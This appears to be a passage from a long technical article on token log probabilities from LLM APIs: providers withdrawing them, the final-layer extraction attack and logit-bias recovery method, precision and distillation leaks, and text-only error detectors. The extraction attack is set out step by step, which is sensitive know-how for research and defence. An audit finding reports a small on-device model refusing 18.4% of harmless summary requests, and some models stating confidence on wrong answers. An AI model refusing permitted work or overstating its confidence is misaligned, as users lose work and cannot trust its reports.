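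The limit of one looks more like a fault than a policy. When OpenAI deliberately blocks logprobs, its API returns a message such as "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". The three newer models instead returned error 500, the general code for a server error. Another developer in the thread then got 20 candidates from GPT-5.4, although the same request still failed on GPT-5.4 mini. That developer also noted that OpenAI had not listed logprobs among GPT-5.1's new features, so OpenAI seems to have both removed and restored access without announcing it.

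Turning reasoning off was not always enough to get logprobs. In January 2026, a developer who wanted a confidence score for classification labels sent GPT-5.1 the same greeting twice. The plain request returned nine logprobs, but the one that required the reply to follow a JSON schema, a fixed data format, returned none. The report, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, describes the same problem with GPT-5.2, while GPT-4.1 returned logprobs even with a schema. The missing logprobs matter because a classifier needs a label in a fixed format, and the label's probability is easy to interpret when the label is a single token.

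OpenAI has not removed logprobs from its older models. In the summer of 2026, after the release of GPT-5.6, a contributor to the forum thread *Truncated probability value returned by GPT4.1* was still retrieving them from GPT-3.5. The contributor also pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol returns none when it runs with high reasoning effort and tools.

### Google's launch and withdrawal

Google offers Gemini through two main interfaces, the Gemini API and Vertex AI, its cloud service for businesses. Dong (2025), a Google employee, announced logprobs on Vertex AI in July 2025 in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. The feature allows k from 1 to 20, and Dong presented it as a way to build more reliable applications.

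About three months later, code that had worked the day before with Gemini 2.5 Flash through the Gemini API began to fail with the error that logprobs were "not enabled" for the model. In the thread *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, one user dated the change to October 24, and another could not find an announcement of it. Logprobs still worked with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro through Vertex AI. A third user, who had relied on Gemini's logprobs for almost a year, described access as very inconsistent, sometimes limited to Vertex AI and sometimes available through both interfaces.

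The next withdrawal affected Vertex AI itself. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that requests for five candidates from the Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro previews had stopped working overnight. A second developer confirmed this and said the requests had just stopped working for Gemini 2.5 too.

Access to Gemini 2.5 must have returned later or continued in some form, because another user, J_Kvt, was still getting logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash in August 2026. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt described trying to get logprobs from the newer models through both interfaces without success, and asked Google whether this was a bug or a deliberate decision. The reply was that the behaviour is "working as intended" and that 3.X models no longer return logprobs.

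### Testing before building

If a model's behaviour is unconfirmed, or it comes from another provider such as xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral, a few test requests are a more reliable guide than an old forum post to whether it returns logprobs. The test should use the same interface and settings as the application. Google also has an interface that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, for example, but Jiri_Podivin reports in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* that it rejected a request for logprobs from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

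An API request can succeed without returning logprobs. OpenAI's API reference lists one option that includes logprobs in the output and a separate setting for the number of candidates. In the March tests, requests that set the number but left out the option succeeded and returned no logprobs. Software that treats a missing logprob as zero would then assign every token a probability of 1. A detector should count the logprobs in each response and send any answer without them to a fallback check.

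Switching reasoning off to get logprobs can also leave more errors undetected. Suppose a model gets 5% of questions wrong with reasoning and 15% wrong without it. If a detector catches half of the errors made without reasoning, 7.5% of the answers still contain an undetected error, compared with 5% if the developer had kept reasoning on and used no detector. The same calculation applies to staying with an older model, such as GPT-4.1, for the 20 candidates it returns.

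### How probabilities expose the final layer

Logprobs contain information about the model as well as about its answer. The reason lies in the step that turns a hidden state $h$ into logits $z$ through the output matrix $W$:

$$z = Wh$$

$W$ has $K$ rows, one per vocabulary token, and $d$ columns, where $d$ is the length of $h$, also called the model's hidden width. In Qwen3-8B, $K$ is 151,936 and $d$ is 4,096, so only 4,096 of the logits can vary independently, and the rest follow from them.

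For example, a toy model might have a hidden state of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and a vocabulary of four tokens whose logits are $a$, $b$, $a+b$ and $a-b$. One prompt gives the hidden state (3, 1) and therefore the logits 3, 1, 4 and 2. Another gives (2, 5) and the logits 2, 5, 7 and −3. An outsider who sees only the logits will notice after a few prompts that the third is always the sum of the first two and the fourth is always their difference. Two numbers are enough to produce all four, so the hidden width must be 2.

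With a real model, the outsider collects logits for many prompts in a table with one row per prompt and one column per token. If the table has more than $d$ rows and more than $d$ columns, its rank (the number of independent columns) equals $d$. Having logprobs instead of logits makes little difference, because subtracting one token's logprob from all the others removes the constant that separates the two at each position.

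The table also reveals most of the output matrix. The columns show how the tokens' logits move together, which determines $W$ except for one ambiguity. For any invertible matrix $G$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns,

$$Wh = (WG)(G^{-1}h)$$

so the outputs can't distinguish $W$ from $WG$.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues demonstrated this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). For less than $20 in API fees, they recovered the output matrices of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to that ambiguity. This revealed the models' hidden widths, 1,024 and 2,048, which OpenAI had not published. The width gives competitors a rough idea of a model's size, which a company may prefer to keep private. The output matrix is only the last layer, so recovering it is not enough to run the model.

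### Getting past the top k

Some APIs that return only 5 or 20 candidates still allow users to recover the logprob of any token. These APIs let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, for example to stop a model from using a certain word. Finlayson shows how to recover logprobs with this feature in *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API*.

The user adds a bias $b$ that is large enough to push the token into the visible list. If $p'$ is the probability that the API then returns, the original probability $p$ satisfies

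$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{-b}\,\frac{p'}{1-p'}$$

Suppose a hidden token has a probability of 0.001, so its odds are 1 to 999. A bias of 6.91 multiplies those odds by 1,000, and the API returns a probability of about 0.50. The user divides the new odds by 1,000 to recover the original probability of 0.001.

This takes one request per token, but the user can treat $k$ tokens at a time by giving them all the same bias. With $\lambda = e^{-b}$ and $S$ as the sum of the $k$ returned probabilities, each original probability is

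$$p_i = \frac{\lambda\,p'_i}{1 - S + \lambda S}$$

For a vocabulary the size of Qwen3-8B's, recovering the whole distribution at one position takes about 7,600 requests at 20 tokens each, instead of 151,936 at one token each. Someone who wants only the most likely tokens needs far fewer requests. They can give a negative bias to the tokens they already know, so that the API returns the next most likely group.

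The same method could in principle give an error detector better entropy estimates, but it breaks the rule against extra calls because each group of tokens requires another call to the model being checked.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. A provider can make the attack harder by leaving the logit bias out of the logprobs it returns, refusing requests that combine logit bias with logprobs, or adding a little random noise. Without the bias, each response covers only the top few tokens, which differ from prompt to prompt, so most of the outsider's table stays empty. A provider can take any of these measures and still return the top 20 logprobs, so extraction of the final layer is a weak explanation for removing logprobs altogether.

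### What twenty logprobs reveal about precision

A computer stores each logit with a limited number of bits. The FP32 format uses 32 bits, BF16 uses 16 and FP8 uses 8. Fewer bits save memory and time but leave larger gaps between the numbers the format can represent. BF16 values between 1 and 2, for instance, are 1/128 apart.

*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2026) shows that users can work out the number format from a single API call. At a given position, every logprob differs from its logit by the same unknown constant. If a user guesses that constant correctly and adds it back to each logprob, the results are all values that the format allows.

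In one of their examples, the first three logprobs are −1.0124, −2.3718 and −2.8288. Adding 3.1374 to each gives 2.1250, 0.7656 and 0.3086, all of which BF16 can represent, allowing for rounding. The search for this constant is quick because the first logit must be one of BF16's 65,536 possible values. That leaves at most one candidate constant per value, and each further logprob eliminates most of those that remain. A BF16 value has about a one in 32 chance of also fitting the coarsest FP8 grid, so 20 values would almost never fit it by accident.

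GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 turned out to use FP32 logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16. This result applies only to the logits, since a model can use other formats elsewhere. Random noise in the returned values would stop the method from working. The researchers consider the leak minor.

Ordinary users can see the coarse grid too. In the thread about GPT-4.1, one contributor lists logprobs of −13.75, −17.5, −19.75 and −19.875, all multiples of one eighth, which is the spacing of BF16 values between 16 and 32. Two candidates with slightly different true scores can therefore come back with identical logprobs, which gives an error detector a margin of exactly zero. The contributor also believes that OpenAI removes special tokens, such as the one that ends an answer, and rescales the remaining probabilities. If so, a detector that calculates the missing probability from the returned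 list will be slightly off.

### How probabilities help others train a copy

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A student that trains on text alone sees only which token the teacher wrote at each position. If it also has the teacher's probabilities, it can learn from the whole list of alternatives by minimising the cross-entropy

$$L = -\sum_i q_i \ln p_i$$

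where $q_i$ is the teacher's probability for token $i$ and $p_i$ is the student's.

The model in the earlier example continues "So long and thanks for" with "all" 44% of the time and "the" 33% of the time. A single written answer shows that "all" is possible. Estimating the 33% for "the" from text alone, with a standard error of one percentage point, would take about 2,200 samples. One response with logprobs gives that probability directly, along with those of the other leading candidates.

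Twenty candidates usually cover nearly all the probability at a position, so they give the student model far more information than the written token does. Distillation from a top-k list works less well than from the full distribution, according to O'Reilly's article. Withholding logprobs makes a copy slower and more expensive to train but can't prevent one, because the text remains available.

### Stated and inferred reasons

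Neither OpenAI nor Google explains the change in its notices. OpenAI gives no reason in the changelog entry for GPT-6 Astra, which lists logprobs as unsupported, or in the error message that sets out its rule for reasoning models. J_Kvt learned from the forum that the behaviour of Gemini 3.X is intentional, but not why.

Outside observers mostly attribute the restrictions to concern about distillation. O'Reilly's article treats it as the main argument for hiding both logprobs and full reasoning, and accepts that companies have to take the risk seriously. Security researchers also cite the leaks from the final layer. Both explanations are plausible, but they are inferences from what a provider stands to lose.

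It seems more likely that Google stopped returning logprobs for newer models to protect them from copying than because of a technical obstacle. The previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro used to return logprobs, so Google's servers could produce them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is older and presumably less worth copying, still returned them in August 2026.

OpenAI's reasons are harder to infer from its record. Its rule depends on reasoning rather than on a model's age, and OpenAI tells developers in its GPT-6 guide to remove the sampling controls temperature and top_p along with logprobs. A custom temperature does not reveal a model's probabilities, so fear of copying can't fully explain the removal of all three. OpenAI may simply run reasoning models with fixed sampling settings and offer few controls over them. But its best models are reasoning models, so the rule also happens to protect the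 outputs that competitors would most like to have.

### The case for access

When the feature was new, Google presented error detection as a reason to return logprobs. In an example from Dong, Gemini was asked to label the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" as positive, negative or neutral. It answered "Neutral" with a logprob of −0.0214, a probability of about 98%, while the runner-up had less than 1%. Dong suggested accepting a label automatically only if its probability was above a threshold such as 90%, and sending it to a person when the top two candidates were close. Applications that followed this advice lost their confidence score if they moved to Gemini 3.

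O'Reilly's article argues more broadly that withholding logprobs is a policy choice, since the model computes them anyway and showing them costs almost nothing. It recommends that providers return at least the top 20 for the whole output, including the reasoning. Most customers don't need this, but the article notes that OpenAI and Google each already run more than one interface and could add an advanced one.

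That proposal would also be the most useful one for distillation, because it would reveal the hidden reasoning text along with its probabilities. The article responds that secrecy also loses providers customers, since developers who need control can move to open models. This is a fair point about incentives, but it doesn't show that a provider would gain more from disclosure than it would lose from easier copying. A company whose best model is well ahead of the open ones may lose more than it gains.

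Logprobs also let outsiders check whether a provider has changed a model without telling anyone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a simple method in which an auditor repeatedly requests a single token, averages the logprobs to smooth out random variation, and tests whether the averages have shifted since an earlier date. This can detect a change as small as one further training step, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. The precision test can also show that a provider has moved to a lower-precision number format.

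Such checks matter to anyone who runs an error detector, because the detector's threshold depends on the model's probabilities. An unannounced update can make it flag too many answers or too few, even if the answers themselves look much the same. Without logprobs, an auditor has to compare written answers and may need thousands of them to detect a small change.

Returning one logprob per written token, as Cohere's API already does, is a compromise between returning 20 candidates and returning none. It is enough to compute sequence probability, which does well on short factual answers. The precision test no longer works, because it has no alternatives to compare. Extracting the final layer becomes much harder, provided users can't steer the output with biases, and a student model learns far less from each response. A provider could go further and return only the sum of the logprobs for a whole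 answer. That would still be enough to compute sequence probability, but it would not show a reviewer which word to check.

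## What a detector can use when only text comes back

A developer who uses GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.1 Pro or any Claude model gets no logprobs. The rule against extra calls also excludes the repeated sampling that most text-only detectors rely on, so the developer has only the text of a single response. The developer can ask the model to include a confidence figure, count hedging words such as "possibly", measure the answer's length, and read the model's reasoning or a summary of it if the provider shows either. A different model can also read the finished answer and estimate whether it is right.

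### A confidence figure is part of the text

Suppose a prompt asks for an answer followed by the probability that it is correct, and the model writes "Canberra, 95%". The model generated both the answer and the figure as text, one token at a time. The 95% is separate from the probability the model gave to "Canberra", which might have been 0.60 or 0.99. The model may also have given "90" almost as much probability as "95", but the user sees only the figure it wrote.

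When a model states its confidence in text, it draws on what it learned in training about which figures tend to follow which answers, whereas a token probability is calculated from the logits. Wang and Zhang warn that a stated figure may reflect a learned style of communication instead of what the model knows. Stated figures also tend to cluster at a few high values. If a model writes "99%" after every answer, every right answer ties with every wrong one, so the AUROC is 0.5.

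A model's stated confidence has some basis in its internal activity. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, produces the figure. Information about confidence appears in the activations immediately after the answer, before the model writes a figure. When the researchers replaced the activations at that position with those from a low-confidence answer, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The logprobs of the answer's tokens explained only about 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at that position explained 38%. Stated confidence therefore contains information that the logprobs lack, but it predicted correctness slightly less well on trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75 for the mean logprob.

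These results are a reason to ask for the answer before the confidence figure, because a figure given first can't take account of an answer the model hasn't written yet.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared stated confidence with token probability on the same answers. They used four sets of questions and asked five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. The stated probability had an average AUROC of 0.702, and the token probability of the guess in the same response had 0.757. For models of this size, AUROC was therefore about 0.055 lower without logprobs. Kim and Kang also replaced some guesses with plausible wrong answers from other models. The stated probability barely distinguished these from correct answers, so it may depend more on how hard the question looks than on the answer itself.

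Some results are much worse. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence on hard questions was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. After a small change in the prompt's wording, Mistral 7B almost never gave a usable confidence figure on three of five datasets, so a detector needs a fallback for answers without one. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.28 to 0.36 for four families of open-weight models, which were more confident in invented facts than in correct answers. A developer could reverse the score if this always happened, but most studies find higher confidence in correct answers, and a developer can only tell which pattern applies by testing on labelled answers.

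### Hedging words, length and visible reasoning

People write "possibly" or "I think" when they are unsure, and a model trained on their writing may do the same. But short answers seldom leave room for such words. Kumaran and colleagues found no hedging in Gemma's trivia answers, which were typically a few tokens long.

A detector can also use the model's reasoning when it is visible. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) compares how often a model hedges in its reasoning with how often it checks its work. Across seven models and three benchmarks, the resulting score had an average AUROC of 0.79. A quarter of the responses had no hedges in their reasoning, and 96.1% of those were correct.

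Some providers show only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out the hedges. In the same study, 35.4% of summaries contained no hedge, compared with 17.7% of full reasoning texts. The overall AUROC was only slightly lower on summaries (0.78) than on full reasoning (0.80).

The amount of hedging may depend partly on the length of the reasoning, since longer reasoning has more places for a hedge to appear. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) adjusted for length and found more frequent hedging in wrong answers than in correct ones on one task, but no clear difference on another.

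The length of a response can indicate error because models often write more when a problem is hard for them. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median length of reasoning was 1.33 to 4.79 times as high for wrong answers as for right ones, depending on the benchmark. The lengths still overlapped heavily, so a detector using length alone would flag many right answers and miss many wrong ones.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that length had an AUROC of 0.838 to 0.929 across eight models on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. Models trained to reason had no advantage over the others. These scores are high for such a simple measure, but they fell by 0.079 to 0.220 when the researchers applied the fitted length score to a different benchmark.

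The relationship can also reverse, with longer reasoning accompanying better answers. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) tested models on extracting causal relationships from documents. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 on the quarter of cases with the shortest reasoning and 0.58 on the quarter with the longest, perhaps because a thorough extraction takes more text. A developer therefore needs labelled answers from the task itself to decide whether to treat a long answer as a warning.

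### The audit of Apple's on-device model

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested all of these signals on the model Apple offers to app developers. The model has about 3 billion parameters and runs on the user's device, but Apple's interface does not return token probabilities.

The first test used 2,900 factual questions. The model's stated confidence averaged 98.8%, yet 67.9% of its answers were both wrong and given with at least 80% confidence. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.471, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. On the same test, the AUROC was 0.47 for Gemma 3 4B, 0.50 for Ministral 3B and 0.52 for Llama 3.2 3B, so the problem is not specific to Apple's model.

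That test used guided decoding, which forces the output into a fixed structure and suppresses the model's reasoning. In a second test, Pandey and colleagues let the model answer freely so that they could evaluate hedging and length fairly. Stated confidence still averaged about 99%. The table gives AUROCs for trivia questions and for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Signal | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
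|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Hedging in the reasoning | 0.543 | 0.590 |
| Hedging and stated confidence combined | 0.555 | 0.598 |
| Response length | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.749 | 0.789 |

Length helped only on the maths problems, where the model worked through several steps. Hedging added nothing once the researchers took length into account. Only repeated sampling worked well on both tasks.

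Combining many weak clues did no better. Pandey and colleagues trained a classifier on 15 features that a user could observe, including readability, length and stated confidence. On 3,019 high-confidence answers from Apple's model, the classifier separated right from wrong with an AUROC of only 0.548. The paper describes that model's errors as harder to spot than those of any comparison model, but it reports a slightly lower AUROC for Gemma, 0.542.

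The model also did badly on questions with a false premise, such as those about something that does not exist. It gave confident invented answers to 69.1% of 110 such questions, compared with 7% to 26% for the other three models. Yet it refused 18.4% of 310 harmless requests for summaries, while the others refused none. The summaries it did write were faithful to the source more often than those of any other model in the test.

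The researchers drew five answers to each question and withheld the result when the answers disagreed too much. On 103 factual questions, this repeated sampling reduced the share of confident wrong answers from 57.3% to 4.9%. However, the system then answered only 28.2% of the questions, and generating five responses to every question drains a phone's battery and breaks the rule against extra calls. Within that rule, the researchers found no reliable way to detect this model's factual errors.

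Pandey and colleagues did not record which version of the operating system they tested, and an update may have changed the model since. Their results cover one small model at one time, so they don't establish whether stated confidence can reveal errors in larger models.

### Stated confidence in stronger models

Wang and Zhang compared 24 text-only methods in June 2026, using two open-weight Qwen3 models (4 and 30 billion parameters), DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. The table gives AUROCs averaged over trivia questions, questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) and questions asked in conversation. The first four methods need only the original response.

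| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5-mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer with a confidence figure | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Two candidate answers, each with a figure | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Several candidates whose figures add up to 100% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Phrases of uncertainty converted to numbers | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
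| Agreement among five sampled answers (SelfCheckGPT) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The first four methods all score far above the 0.47 to 0.53 that stated confidence reached on Apple's model. The third works best. With it, the model gives a response like "Canberra 70%, Sydney 20%, none of these 10%", so it has to compare possible answers before it gives a probability. The result resembles a list of top-k probabilities, but it covers whole answers and the model writes the numbers itself.

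This method beat repeated sampling by 0.07 for GPT-5-mini but did worse than sampling on the other three models. Qwen3-30B did worse than the much smaller Qwen3-4B when it gave a single figure, so model size alone does not explain the differences.

A model's stated confidence can be far too high even when it ranks answers fairly well. On HotpotQA with the single-figure prompt, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 64 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and 12 for GPT-5-mini.

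Two newer models did better still on easier questions. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 and asked for a confidence figure in the same response (*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*). The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Claude. Agreement with three more sampled answers reached only 0.765 and 0.790, partly because the models sometimes made the same mistake in every sample.

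These estimates are imprecise because DeepSeek made only nine errors and Claude eight. They also depend on careful grading. Meyer and colleagues checked every apparent error by hand, found that several answers were correct, and dropped one disputed question. Without that check, correct answers given with high confidence would have counted as confident errors.

The wording of the request also affects the confidence a model reports. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request without changing its meaning, the reported confidence for 4% to 9% of the same answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. A threshold is therefore valid only for the prompt the developer used to choose it.

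Reasoning may be one cause of the improvement, because it lets a model consider other answers before stating its confidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than similar models without reasoning. But *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies and found that 72% of wrong answers came with a stated confidence above 80 out of 100. The most capable models also differed from one another. GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all of its answers between 90 and 100, while Claude Fable 5 spread its figures more widely.

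Results differed on a task with a low success rate. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) asked models to identify who wrote a text. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 understated their confidence, and only 0.3% and 0.4% of their answers, respectively, named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 5% of the time but stated an average confidence of 43%. So stated confidence can be a good signal in a strong model, but a developer has to test it on the particular model and task.

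### Borrowing confidence from another model

If the original model's own statements are unreliable, a developer can turn to a second model. An early version of this idea dates from 2023, when GPT-4 did not return probabilities. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023) kept GPT-4's answer but took the confidence from Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model, which answered the same question separately. Llama's confidence in its own answer predicted GPT-4's errors better than the confidence GPT-4 stated. The paper also mixed the two figures:

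$$C = (1-\alpha)\,C_{\text{main}} + \alpha\,C_{\text{substitute}}$$

With equal weights ($\alpha = 0.5$), a stated confidence of 0.95 and a borrowed confidence of 0.55 give 0.75. The method works to the extent that the same questions are hard for both models. But the borrowed confidence doesn't depend on GPT-4's answer, so it would be the same whether that answer was right or wrong. Cross-model perplexity avoids this by measuring how predictable the closed model's answer is to the substitute model.

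### Pinocchio, a scorer trained on other models' answers

A second model can also learn directly from examples of right and wrong answers. For *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) collected 32,419 answers from seven models: Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, Kimi 3, GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-397B. The questions came from 20 benchmarks, 11 of which include images. The researchers looked for benchmarks on which strong models get 20% to 80% of questions right, because the second model needs plenty of mistakes to learn from.

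Pinocchio is an 8-billion-parameter open-weight model trained on answers labelled right or wrong to predict the label. It takes the question and the answer as input, and optionally the names of the benchmark and the model that wrote the answer. It then outputs one of two tokens, "i" for incorrect or "ii" for correct. A softmax over the logits of these two tokens gives the probability that the answer is right.

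The score is a token probability, but it comes from Pinocchio, a model whose weights the developer can run. They don't have to query the original model again. Scoring an answer takes about a tenth of a second on one graphics processor, and a released version with 0.8 billion parameters works about as well.

On new questions answered by the same seven models, Pinocchio had an AUROC of 0.862. The other methods in the main comparison did much worse. Length scored 0.566, and GPT-5-mini scored 0.532 when it judged the answers without special training. The models' stated confidence scored 0.610, but Hayes and colleagues asked for it in a follow-up prompt, so this figure may not apply to confidence requested in the same prompt as the answer.

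Much of Pinocchio's performance comes from recognising hard questions. Accuracy on the 20 benchmarks ranged from 17% to 88%, and a score based only on each benchmark's accuracy would reach an AUROC of about 0.75 on the test answers. Pinocchio's AUROC fell to 0.813 when the researchers withheld the names of the benchmark and the model. Within single benchmarks, it averaged 0.793, ranging from 0.557 to 0.958.

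Pinocchio's scores also depend on the answer. One test used 397 questions that some of the models answered correctly and others did not. Comparing answers to the same question holds difficulty constant, and Pinocchio still ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.726. It may partly be detecting the writing style of stronger models, which are right more often. Explicit hedging has little effect, since adding or removing words such as "maybe" changed the AUROC by less than 0.02.

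Pinocchio therefore estimates how difficult the question is and how plausible the answer looks, not how confident the original model was. It would give the same text the same score whether that model had put nearly all its probability on that answer or split it almost evenly between two.

Because of this independence, Pinocchio can score models that contributed no answers to its training. Across thirteen such models, its AUROC averaged 0.814, ranging from 0.783 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.863 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was 0.804 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after Pinocchio was trained. Performance depended heavily on the variety of training answers. A version trained only on answers from the four strongest models averaged 0.649 on eleven unseen models, and adding answers from the three weaker ones raised this to 0.814.

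Hayes and colleagues also compared Pinocchio with scores that need more access. On 700 hard questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, Pinocchio had an AUROC of 0.811, while the mean logprob scored 0.413 and semantic entropy 0.476. The comparison exaggerates how well Pinocchio judges individual answers, because Llama's accuracy varied from 2% to 53% across the seven benchmarks. Ranking the answers only by Llama's accuracy on their benchmark would give about the same AUROC. Still, the result shows that access to logprobs does not guarantee a useful score on hard problems.

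Pinocchio's scores will probably need adjusting before a developer can use them as probabilities. On four unseen open-weight models, its estimates differed from actual accuracy by about 26 percentage points on average. Fitting a correction to 100 labelled answers reduced the gap to between 6 and 8 points.

Pinocchio is less suited to long documents because it cuts each response to 800 characters. It also cannot locate the step where an argument goes wrong. When Hayes and colleagues applied it to individual reasoning steps, its AUROC was only 0.53.

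## Whether a returned probability is the model's confidence in its answer

A developer whose provider returns logprobs still has to find out what the numbers measure. The server may adjust the probabilities before reporting them, and a required output format can push a token's probability to 100%. Even an unadjusted logprob describes only one token, given everything the model has already written, which may include pages of reasoning. Some of these effects only shift the threshold at which a detector should flag an answer, while others change which answers look riskiest.

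### Raw and processed logprobs

Before choosing a token, serving software can adjust the logits by adding a bias to particular tokens, penalising tokens that already appear in the text, and dividing all the logits by the temperature. It can also rule out unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Neither setting controls how many logprobs the server returns. Raw logprobs are computed from the logits before all these adjustments, and processed logprobs from the logits after them.

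Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling. The table shows the effect on the two positions used earlier: the contested one, where the written token has one strong rival, and the scattered one, where it has 48 weak rivals.

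| Quantity | Contested, T = 1 | Scattered, T = 1 | Contested, T = 0.5 | Scattered, T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of written token | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Logprob of written token | −0.65 | −0.65 | −0.54 | −0.02 |
| Margin | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| Token entropy | 0.89 | 2.55 | 0.69 | 0.16 |

At a temperature of 1, the two logprobs are equal and the scattered position has the higher entropy. At 0.5, the scattered position looks almost certain and has much lower entropy than the other, because squaring the probabilities nearly eliminates its 48 small rivals but leaves the other position's single large rival in place. A detector that computes entropy from processed logprobs can therefore rank the same two answers in opposite orders at different temperatures.

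Cut-offs can distort the score more. Top-p sampling with p set to 0.5 would keep only the written token at both positions, giving it a processed logprob of 0. Penalties also distort the score. Suppose an answer mentions Canberra twice and a penalty lowers the word's logit by 1 the second time. Its processed probability falls from 0.95 to 0.87, although the model's confidence in the fact has not fallen. Raw logprobs avoid that error, but if the penalty makes the model write another word, that word's raw logprob will be low.

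vLLM, the open-source server, returns raw logprobs by default, and an operator can switch to processed ones. Its previous engine used the values left after penalties and temperature, so anyone who upgrades from it has to choose a new threshold. The table follows the order of steps in vLLM's code.

| Step | Changes raw logprobs | Changes processed logprobs |
|---|---|---|
| Required format, such as a JSON schema | Yes | Yes |
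| List of allowed tokens, banned words | No | Yes |
| Logit bias | No | Yes |
| Penalties for repeated tokens | No | Yes |
| Temperature | No | Yes, except with greedy decoding |
| Top-k and top-p cut-offs | No | Yes, except with greedy decoding |

OpenAI's API also seems to calculate logprobs without applying the user's sampling settings. Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues report that it typically calculates them at a temperature of 1, whatever temperature the user chose. The example code in OpenAI's guide fits this account. It sets the temperature to 0 and uses the logprobs as a measure of confidence, but nearly every written token would have a probability of 1 if the API applied that temperature first. According to a contributor to the forum thread *Is there a way to receive the top_p probabilities?*, the API also ignores top-p when it lists alternative tokens, so the list can include tokens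 that the model had no chance of writing.

A developer can check whether any API applies the temperature to the logprobs it returns by sending the same prompt at temperatures of 1 and 0.5 and comparing the gap between the two highest logprobs. If it does, the gap at 0.5 is double the gap at 1. Otherwise, the gap stays about the same.

### Formats that make a token certain

Many applications need the answer in a fixed structure, such as a JSON object with a field called "answer" that must contain "yes" or "no". To guarantee this, the server works out at each position which tokens the structure allows and sets the logits of all the others to minus infinity. The allowed tokens then share the whole probability:

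$$p'_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in A} p_j}$$

Here $A$ is the set of allowed tokens. If $A$ contains only one token, that token gets a probability of exactly 1, however low its probability was before the other tokens were excluded.

A schema is more worrying where the model has a real choice of what to write. Suppose a user asks whether a contract is valid, and the model gives 0.60 to openings such as "It depends", 0.30 to "yes" and 0.10 to "no". A schema that allows only "yes" or "no" raises "yes" to 0.75. On a second question, the model gives 0.70 to "yes" and 0.28 to "no", and the same schema raises "yes" only to 0.71. The first answer now looks more reliable than the second, although without the schema the model would probably not have answered "yes" or "no" to the first question.

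Choosing raw logprobs does not prevent this. vLLM 0.11.2 applies the schema's restriction before it calculates any logprobs, so even the raw values reflect the forced format. According to AWS's *Structured Outputs and Tool Calling*, a guide to running vLLM on Amazon's AI chips, standard vLLM also applies the restriction before sampling. vLLM applies a plain list of allowed tokens only after it records the raw values, so a developer who needs a one-token label can use such a list instead of a schema. In the contract example, "yes" would then keep its raw probability of 0.30, and the missing 0.60 would be a warning that neither label fits.

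With other providers, the alternative tokens may show which method is in use. If they include a token that the schema forbids, with an ordinary logprob, the provider calculated the values before applying the restriction. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 may not return any logprobs to inspect, since *GPT-5.1/5.2* reports getting an empty list whenever the request included a schema.

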